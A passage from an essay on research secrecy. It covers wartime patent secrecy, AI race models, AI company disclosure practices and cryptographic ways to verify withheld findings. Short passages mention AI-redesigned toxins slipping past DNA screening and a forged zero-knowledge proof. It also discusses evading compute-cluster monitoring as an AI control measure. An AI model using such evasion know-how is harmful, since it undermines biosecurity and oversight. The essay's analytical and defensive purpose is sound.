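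The loss seems to have been temporary. It was clearest in inventions that came three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy delayed a generation of later work but did not cause people to forget the ideas. The effect on companies' patenting lasted longer, and was still visible in the late 1950s. Companies that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and small companies without a government customer reacted most. Gross can't be certain that the companies invented less, because they might have kept their inventions as trade secrets instead.

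Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, while about a tenth of comparable terms from other patents did. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

However, Gross found no detectable loss of later inventions for companies working on government war research. These companies could ask permission to tell other trusted people about a secret invention. They also had public money and a guaranteed customer, so the comparison doesn't prove that limited sharing prevented a loss. The finding fits the type H case, where refusing to share with trusted laboratories caused the damage.

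The orders seem to have kept the public from learning of the inventions early. Until 1945, new terms from the secret patents were no more common in books and open patents than other new terms, and then their use suddenly rose. But a spy would not have left any trace in these records, and Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies are known to have succeeded.

He could not work out how much the country as a whole lost because of the policy. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests the loss may have been limited, but there is no similar group of unaffected fields to compare them with.

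### Scientists without foreign journals

Scientists lost access to far more knowledge in the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when the war split scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926 and, in the first years after the war, kept them out of most international conferences.

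After 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Scientists probably did not know about the newer work, rather than leaving it out from patriotism, because they kept citing enemy research from before the war about as much as expected.

To measure the effect of this ignorance, Iaria and colleagues compared groups of scientists who lived through the war in the same country. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from Germany and its allies, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents.

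The war could have harmed these scientists in other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tested several. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. Their result held when they repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and allowed for changes that affected a whole field or camp.

These scientists were cut off from nearly everything new from the other side, including conversations at conferences, and almost all of it was harmless, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate the effect of withholding a few dangerous findings. But the loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Withholding a few papers could therefore do a lot of damage if they were among the best in the field. Nobody knows how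 often dangerous findings are also the ones other scientists most need.

### Restricting research and data

A government can avoid some decisions about publication by acting before there is anything to publish. In 2012 the NSABB recommended that officials identify risky work early instead of waiting until a manuscript was ready. In October 2014 the Obama administration suspended funding for some experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous.

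In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the existing rules. It also called for a public source of information about the projects concerned, so that people could learn that the work existed but not how to do it. Some microbiologists objected that the order's definition was broad enough to include routine work, such as studies of drug resistance. Cancelling an experiment ensures that its results can't leak, but it also means that nobody learns them, including people who would use them to build a defence.

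A similar dispute has begun over the data used to train AI models of biology. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on genomes from across the living world, left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. By early 2026 some biosecurity researchers were proposing to restrict access to the data itself. Most of it would stay open, but only vetted users would get the small share most likely to help someone design a dangerous virus.

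Critics have a good argument against leaving virus genomes out of an open model's training data, since anyone with the skill can train the model further on genomes that are already public. The omission also makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines. Restrictions on new data would be harder to get around, but the harm they did to research would depend on how quickly honest researchers could get access. It would be serious if each had to wait as long as the CDC waited for the type H bacteria.

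### When a slower field is the purpose

Some defenders of secrecy would take these studies as evidence that it works. Someone who shares Leake's fear that published ideas hasten dangerous AI would welcome a 30% fall in the output of researchers working on AI capabilities. If any field is heading for a catastrophe that nobody yet knows how to prevent, a delay gives people time to find a way to prevent it.

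The reply is reasonable, and it means that an estimate of lost papers or patents is not enough to show that secrecy is a mistake. But secrecy helps only if it slows the dangerous work more than it slows the remedy. Suppose attackers would be ready in five years and defenders in four. If secrecy delays the attackers by two years and the defenders by one, the defenders will be ready two years before the attackers instead of one. If it delays the attackers by two years but the defenders by four, the defenders will be ready a year after the attackers.

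The evidence gives some reason to worry about the second outcome. The type H team delayed antitoxin testing by at least two years, and there is no sign that it delayed an attacker. In Gross's study, secrecy did the most harm to small companies working alone, while companies working with the government continued their work. If AI researchers stopped publishing, the largest laboratories could likewise keep working from their own results, but independent safety researchers would have much less to study. Defenders of secrecy can answer that a trusted network would give independent researchers what they need, though Leake admitted that no such network existed in 2024.

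### Measuring the cost

An independent office could keep a confidential register of withheld findings, recording why the authors withheld each one, who asked for access, how long they waited, and when a defence became available. When the authors released a finding, outside experts would check it for errors and note whether someone else had wasted time rediscovering it. After some years, the office could report how often secrecy had kept a mistake from being corrected, as with type H, and whether sharing findings with trusted laboratories had prevented this.

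To separate the effect of secrecy from the importance of the findings, the office would need something like the single release date that helped Gross. It could take findings that reviewers thought nearly safe to publish and release each one after either six months or two years, chosen at random. Biology alone would probably provide too few cases, but patents could add more, since the US government still issues secrecy orders. Gross counts 1,171 between 2005 and 2015.

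Researchers would still learn very little from such a register about the attacks that secrecy prevented. It might reveal attempts to steal a withheld finding, and intelligence agencies might know of weapons programmes that had stalled because they lacked such a finding. Without such evidence, researchers could measure the harm secrecy causes far more precisely than the harm it prevents.

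## Competition, careers and loyalty as reasons for secrecy

Outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher is withholding a finding to prevent an attack or to beat a rival. Nobody has counted how often researchers call a finding "too dangerous to share" when they have another motive, because the people who know have little reason to admit it. There is better evidence about how often scientists and companies withhold things for reasons unrelated to safety. But competition may also create a safety reason for secrecy, if laboratories take fewer precautions when they know how close their rivals are.

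### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

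A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. The team behind loses nothing by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its own precautions to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

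Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win and can't see anyone close behind, so it takes more care. Only weak teams gamble heavily, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. With two teams and *e* at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
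|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When *μ* is 4, telling the teams about each other nearly triples the risk. This would give a laboratory a safety reason to hide how advanced it is.

The result depends on how much the teams dislike each other, because a team that can accept its rival's success won't risk everything to prevent it. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

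### Adding luck

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. In their version, two states compete, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between their scores and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6.

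Learning about a rival's capabilities now has two effects. If states discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to catch up and the leader has little to fear. If they discover they are close, they cut corners on safety. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains them little, so the first effect is larger and openness about capabilities makes the race safer. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6.

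Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he offered no proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviet Union had demonstrated a real lead.

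What happened next fits the model less well. The Americans now knew they were well ahead, which should have calmed them, but by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. The other cases are also brief, and an author looking for examples that fit a theory can usually find some. The safest conclusion from the two models is that disclosure can make a race better or worse, depending on how close the rivals are, how hostile they are and how much luck is involved.

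*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Nobody in the experiment faced a real disaster, so it is better evidence of how competition affects people's choices than of how a laboratory would weigh a catastrophe.

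Even a laboratory that fully accepts the model of Armstrong and colleagues has a reason to hide only how capable it is, not an accident, a failed safety test or its doubts about a forecast. AI companies also sell their systems, and independent firms rank them, so rivals already know roughly who is close. Rivals can't see unreleased work, but if Kokotajlo is right that the companies are racing about as hard as they can, seeing it would not make them race much harder.

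A leader might even use openness to end a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race encourages secrecy and so makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A laboratory that says the race forces it to keep secrets may be helping to prolong the race.

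### A number that outsiders got wrong

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. He suggested that laboratories use such figures to set limits, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data.

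Kaplan also disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

This matters to people who want to control AI by monitoring large computer centres. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to a plan that would let researchers publish new algorithms safely because inspectors would monitor every computer cluster powerful enough to exploit them. If a leading model needs less computing than the planners thought, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to build one. A commenter cautioned that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models and that the most powerful may have needed more computing.

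Companies have a commercial reason to hide such numbers, which reveal how efficiently they train their models. There is also a safety reason, because a small developer who learns that reaching the frontier costs less than it seemed may decide to try. But while the number was secret, people working on AI safety could have been planning around the wrong one. Kaplan's disclosure helps both groups, and it is not obvious which it helps more.

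### What AI companies keep back

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, once published much of its best work. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting of papers (cited in The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

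Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and others used it to build products that compete with Google's.

DeepMind could have defended these rules on safety grounds, since Leake and others think such papers hasten dangerous AI. But according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others. That is harder to justify as a safety measure, because a poor test score doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The company reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, but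 safety could be a reason in that case, because an attacker might exploit them.

Safety documents have also come late. Companies usually release a new model with a "model card" that describes what the model can do and how they tested it. In early April 2025, Google told Fortune (2025) that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research system weeks after releasing the system.

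The widest survey of such practices is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

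The fall happened partly because the researchers rewrote many of the questions, made several harder, and added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and how the models affect society. A company could cite safety as a reason to hide some details of its training, but it also has legal reasons. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over the books in their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the thirteen companies published none of the key information about their environmental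 impact, and it is hard to see how that information could help anyone cause a catastrophe.

Wan and colleagues found that the five companies in their sample that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If danger were the main reason for silence, companies would probably be quiet about dangerous subjects and open about the rest, but the scores don't fit that pattern. However, the index covers ordinary information, so it can't show how many dangerous findings companies have withheld, or why.

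### Promises not to criticise

Some secrecy protects a company from criticism by its own staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who later wrote about secret AGI projects, refused to sign.

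Safety concerns don't justify an agreement like this. OpenAI already had an ordinary confidentiality clause that it could use to stop people from revealing dangerous techniques. The extra promise covered opinions, including the opinion that OpenAI was careless. Because the company also hid the promise, the public could take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it, but kept agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. Employees must still keep its technical secrets, but whistleblower laws now protect some disclosures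 the company might prefer to prevent.

### What competitors may tell each other

A laboratory that finds something dangerous might want to warn its rivals privately, but American antitrust law makes this awkward. It forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They may exchange information, but a court can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement, or as harmful to competition in itself.

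Suppose the group that discovered how to combine techniques A and B works for a company and warns a competitor's safety staff that the combination is dangerous. The warning alone probably carries little legal risk, but it is of limited use unless the competitor acts on it. If the two companies agree not to sell anything that combines A and B, they have agreed to limit what customers can buy. The network Soares proposed in 2023 would face the same difficulty, because its members would promise not to use what they shared to build stronger AI.

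A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 tests whether the law bars AI companies from agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying users of the companies' chatbots accuse the companies of making such an agreement. Six days before the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slower pace, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs object to an agreement, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

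Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude.

Hawley's worry is reasonable, since companies that meet privately to discuss danger can also discuss prices. But the suit rests largely on public statements, so lawyers have even more reason to discourage private talks. A company is legally safest if it decides alone whether to publish a finding or withhold it. The legal risk makes selective disclosure harder, because its supporters often want a laboratory to tell a few specialists, many of whom work for its competitors. It also gives a respectable excuse to companies that never wanted to share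 their findings.

### Being beaten to publication

University scientists have less to sell, but they compete for credit. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed American geneticists for *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002). Of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Such refusals had prevented 28% of the geneticists from confirming published research.

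Only 12% said that they had refused a request themselves. Of these, 80% mentioned the effort of producing what the other person wanted, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. The gap between 47% and 12% may mean that a few people refuse many requests, or that scientists remember other people's refusals better than their own. The requests were for ordinary, harmless data behind papers already in print. The frequency of these refusals is relevant when judging a scientist's claim that her data are too dangerous to share.

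In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what scientists lose when a rival publishes first. They used a database where biologists deposit protein structures, often before publishing, to identify teams that were working on the same protein without knowing each other's results. The losing team's paper was 2.5% less likely to be published at all and 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal, and it received about 20% fewer citations. The effect on careers was modest. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a much larger loss, so fear of losing a race probably causes more secrecy than the real penalty would justify.

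In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that teams worked out the structures of the most promising proteins faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. These real teams traded quality for speed, much as the teams do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, although they were competing for a better journal and risked only a less accurate protein structure.

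The wish for credit makes a scientist keep her work secret until it is ready, but then publish it as soon as she can, even if the finding is dangerous. Breit's wartime committee dealt with this by promising physicists that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. A scientist who is given such a promise and still wants to publish immediately must care about something besides priority.

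### Loyalty and the burden of a secret

People also keep secrets because a friend or colleague asked them to. A researcher who follows the Alignment Forum's rule for exfohazards may keep quiet about a danger she thinks is imaginary, so her silence isn't evidence that she believes in it. If ten experts in a group keep the same secret, an outsider may assume they all take the danger seriously, even if only one does and the rest are keeping a promise.

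In 2018 the psychologists Michael Slepian and Katharine Greenaway reported that people felt closer to someone who had confided in them, though the secret could also burden them. That closeness may help a research group, because members who trust one another can admit their doubts. But it also makes leaving the group harder, as well as telling outsiders that its secrets are not worth much.

Slepian and two colleagues collected accounts of more than 13,000 secrets for *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017). People thought about their secrets while alone much more often than they had to hide them in conversation. The more often they thought about a secret, the worse they tended to feel, while how often they hid it made little difference. If this applies to dangerous research, a rule that makes leaks less likely may not help someone who keeps thinking about the finding.

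These were mostly personal secrets, such as infidelities, and the studies mainly show correlations, so it may simply be that unhappy people dwell on their secrets more. Etienne LeBel and Christopher Wilbur tried and failed to replicate an earlier claim by Slepian and others that people preoccupied with a big secret judge hills to be steeper. But the main finding fits Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI, and it suggests a simple precaution. A group could name someone outside the project who is allowed to know the secret and whom any member can talk to. That person would also be less loyal to the group, and so better placed to say that a secret is silly.

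### Separating the motives

Outsiders can't read a laboratory's motives, but they can ask what it would do if only one of them were at work.

| Question | If it fears misuse | If it has another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Would it still withhold the finding if its rivals privately had it? | Yes | No, if it wants to stay ahead |
| Does it publish bad news about itself? | Yes, unless the news helps attackers | Rarely |
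| Does it tell people who could build a defence but couldn't compete with it? | Yes | Only under pressure |
| Does the secrecy end when the paper, patent or product is ready? | No, it ends when a defence is ready | Yes |
| Would its members keep the secret if strangers had made the discovery? | Yes | Not if they are silent out of loyalty |

The first question works only if rivals have the finding but haven't published it. Once it is public, even a laboratory that cares only about safety has little left to protect, so releasing it then proves nothing. The question is also hypothetical, so a company can answer it however it likes. Bad news is more useful because outsiders can often check what happened. Someone else may test the model that performed badly, or a former employee may describe the accident.

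By these tests, DeepMind's reported refusal to publish poor results looks commercially motivated. So does its six-month embargo, since six months is a long time in a product race and nothing suggests that defenders would be ready when the embargo ended. OpenAI's promises of silence fail these tests even more clearly. Anthropic's handling of HAWK passes the third test, because the company warned the scheme's designers before it told the public. But a company that sells AI models also gains from announcing that one of them has broken a cipher.

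A laboratory that knows the tests can prepare for them, for example by publishing a few mild failures to make its silence about a serious one more believable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders can learn a lot from these figures, but the company chose which ones to publish. A laboratory's actions before anyone asked and disclosures that damaged it are better evidence.

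### When both reasons are true

A company can reply that a commercial motive for secrecy doesn't make the secrecy unjustified. A pharmacy locks up its morphine partly because thieves would sell it and partly because it is worth money, and the second motive is no reason to leave it unlocked. Szilard stood to profit from his secret patent on the chain reaction, but he was still right that the idea could lead to a bomb. If publishing the combination of A and B would help attackers more than defenders, the group should withhold it, even if its employer welcomes the secrecy for other reasons.

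This reply is correct when people can check how dangerous a finding is. Outsiders usually can't, so they have to rely on the estimate of a company that profits from secrecy. A second motive, such as profit, is therefore a reason to have someone else estimate the danger, but only a weak reason to reject the secrecy.

The company also has to show that each thing it hides is dangerous. A good safety reason for hiding one thing is easily used to justify hiding related things. In 2025 a MIRI employee openly separated what MIRI withheld for safety from what it withheld for other reasons. If the company did the same, it might withhold how A and B fit together because of the danger and its sales forecasts because they are trade secrets, but find no reason to withhold the accident report.

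## How hidden reasoning can be checked

A company that profits from secrecy should not be the only judge of how dangerous its finding is. Outsiders can check some of what it withholds without reading the finding itself, and biologists and computer scientists tried several methods for this in 2025 and 2026. The methods can confirm different things. For instance, one may prove that a finding existed on a certain date, but not that it is correct.

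### Saying how much is missing

In the 2019 debate over *The AI Timelines Scam*, one commenter wanted forecasters to publish their full probability estimate and the share of their reasons they were withholding. The commenter thought this would do very little harm. Forecasts about AI are often wrong, and the more likely a forecast is to be wrong, the less anyone can gain from what it reveals.

A percentage of one's reasons is hard to interpret, though. Publishing two probabilities would be clearer, one based on all the reasons and one that leaves out the secret ones. Suppose the group that discovered how to combine techniques A and B puts the chance that a cheap route to catastrophe exists at 80%, or 10% without its secret reasons. The group is then claiming that its secret evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. An outsider who accepts only the public reasoning can use the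 10%, and she knows that the increase to 80% depends on trusting the group.

She can't test the factor of 36, which the group may have invented. If the group published such pairs for many forecasts, she could eventually see whether the secret reasons had made its estimates more accurate. But that takes many questions with clear answers, and catastrophes are rare. Attackers can also infer from a large factor that the group has found something specific.

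### Asking an arbiter

A sceptic in the same debate suggested telling the secret to someone both sides trust. Suppose Alice tells Carol, who then tells Bob how dangerous the secret is. This may satisfy Bob, but it reassures someone who has never met Carol much less, because Bob's reasons for trusting her may be as private as Alice's reasons for worrying.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and Carol, the arbiter, would confirm a real danger nine times in ten. If she would also confirm an imaginary danger three times in ten, her endorsement triples the odds and raises the outsider's estimate to 25%. If she is Alice's friend and would confirm an imaginary danger eight times in ten, the estimate rises only to 11%. To help outsiders judge her reliability, the group could test her on harmless arguments with planted mistakes and publish how many she caught.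 It could also let its critics choose a second arbiter, though each added arbiter might leak the secret.

Anthropic already uses arbiters on a large scale. Its AI models search open-source software for security flaws, and it hires outside security firms to reproduce the findings. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November these firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. The firms concentrate on the most serious findings, so this rate may not hold for the 31,000 or so they haven't reviewed. They also work for Anthropic, but the software's maintainers see the reports too, so a firm that approved everything would probably get caught.

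An arbiter for A and B would have a harder job because she couldn't safely reproduce a catastrophe. She could only say whether the argument seemed sound to her.

### Sealing the reasoning and opening it later

A group can also prove later what it knew today. It does this with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Anyone who has the text can calculate the code, but nobody has a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find a second text with the same code. To make a commitment, the group publishes

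c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function, m is the text and r is a random number. When it later reveals m and r, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is c.

A toy version needs only a calculator. Suppose researchers in the field have a numbered list of 100 techniques, on which A is 17 and B is 42. The group's text m is then 1742, and it picks 63 as its random number r. The toy hash function joins the two numbers, squares the result and keeps the middle five digits:

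174263² = 30,367,593,169, so c = 67593

The group publishes 67593. Years later it reveals 1742 and 63, and anyone can confirm that it had the pair in mind all along.

The random number r prevents guessing. A list of 100 techniques contains only 4,950 pairs, so without r an attacker could calculate the code for every pair and see which one matched. A two-digit r would barely slow him down, but a real one has dozens of digits. The toy function can also produce only 100,000 different codes, so the group could search for a different pair that gives 67593 and pretend it had meant that one. Nobody knows how to do this with a good modern hash function such as SHA-3.

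Anthropic used SHA-3 in this way when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of which nobody had fixed yet. They described some of these flaws vaguely and published a code for the detailed report on each. They promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software about the flaw. Until a report is released, its code proves very little, because the file behind it "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues admitted.

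Commitments are more useful for judging the past. An organisation that had committed in 2019 to its secret reasons for expecting AGI soon could now open the file and show whether it had been bluffing. If in 1974 IBM had given a notary a sealed account of how it designed DES, nobody would have had to take its word twenty years later. The group with A and B would gain less, because its file might never be safe to open.

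A dishonest forecaster can also abuse commitments. Suppose he picks five yes-or-no questions about the coming year, which have 32 possible sets of answers. He writes down all 32 and publishes a code for each on different websites. At the end of the year he reveals only the set that was completely right, and people who don't know about the others think he beat odds of 31 to 1.

A complete public list makes this harder. By November, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a code, and it marks any commitment it drops as withdrawn. On such a list, 31 withdrawn entries beside a single success would look suspicious. However, if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the code and the date, not what the mistake was. A ledger also can't stop someone from making commitments elsewhere under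 another name.

The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says it can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the code. A sceptic should therefore rely on the earliest copy of the page that someone outside the company saved.

### Proving a result without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026 for a finding about elliptic curve cryptography, which protects systems such as Bitcoin and secure websites. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, but none exists yet.

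*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. Google's team had previously published such attacks in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, which are the detailed instructions for the quantum computer. It still wanted people to believe the estimate, because cryptocurrency users who think they have plenty of time may put off switching to safer methods. It also worried that an unsupported number could itself cause a panic.

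The proof concerns one step that takes up most of the attack. Google wrote a program that does the following:

1. It takes the secret circuit and publishes a hash of it, which serves as a commitment.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test problems, so the team can't pick problems that its circuit happens to solve.
3. It runs the circuit on every problem, checks the answers, and counts the operations and qubits.

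A cryptographic tool then produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and that the circuit passed. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of problems, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or less than 1 in 10^39. A smaller error rate doesn't matter much, because the attack would fail at most 1% of the time.

Readers can use the operation count for this step to estimate the count for the whole attack. In the design that uses fewer qubits, the step needs at most 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations. Adding about 0.2 million for looking up values and multiplying the sum by the 28 repetitions gives about 81 million, which is within the 90 million that Google claimed. The proof doesn't cover the figure of half a million physical qubits because that figure depends on assumptions about hardware.

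In April, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how a researcher exploited mistakes in Google's program, which he or she could find because Google had published it. The forged proof passed the official check even though it put the number of computationally demanding operations at zero. Google fixed the mistakes, and its own estimates were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs do not remove the need for trust, because readers who would otherwise have trusted quantum scientists must trust programmers and cryptographers instead.

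The secret did not last long. Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the Google paper, says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the improvement about a year earlier and that colleagues questioned whether he should publish it. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. Two months after it appeared, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that need similar resources. He had worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained a more efficient way to multiply. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year.

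He now thinks such proofs are a bad way to share research, and wrote that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals can also learn from the proof whom to threaten.

He is probably right in this case, since nobody had a quantum computer on which to misuse the circuits during those two months. But his first two objections apply to any public warning about a secret finding, with or without a proof. A group can avoid them only by saying nothing, which leaves defenders without a warning.

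### Why an argument in prose is different

Google could use a zero-knowledge proof because everyone agrees on how to test the circuit. The circuit solves an arithmetic problem, and a program can check the answer. A laboratory could in principle do the same for a secret theorem, because software can already check whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones.

No program can test the claim that combining A and B would let a few people cause a catastrophe. Readers have to judge whether the evidence is reliable and whether the group has overlooked some practical obstacle. The group could translate its argument into formal logic and prove, without showing the argument, that its conclusion follows from its premises. But readers would have to see the premises to judge whether they are true, and that would reveal how A and B fit together. If the group kept the premises secret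 too, even a valid proof would give readers no reason to believe the conclusion, because the group could have used the conclusion as its only premise.

The group could use a public AI model as the test and prove that the model rated the secret argument nine out of ten. Outsiders could then try the model on their own arguments to see how easily bad ones get high ratings, which they can rarely do with a human arbiter. However, the group could have rewritten a weak argument many times until the model rated it highly.

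Some parts of the group's case may still be computations, such as a simulation or a cost estimate, and the group could prove those separately. Someone has to read the rest of the argument.

### Letting approved readers in

Those readers can be a limited group rather than the whole public. The best-known example of tiered access concerns companies that make DNA to order, which use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI could redesign toxins so that this software missed many of them. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the toxins.

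The team kept the problem secret for ten months while it developed a fix with the software's makers, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fix. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences before the fix and a few percent afterwards.

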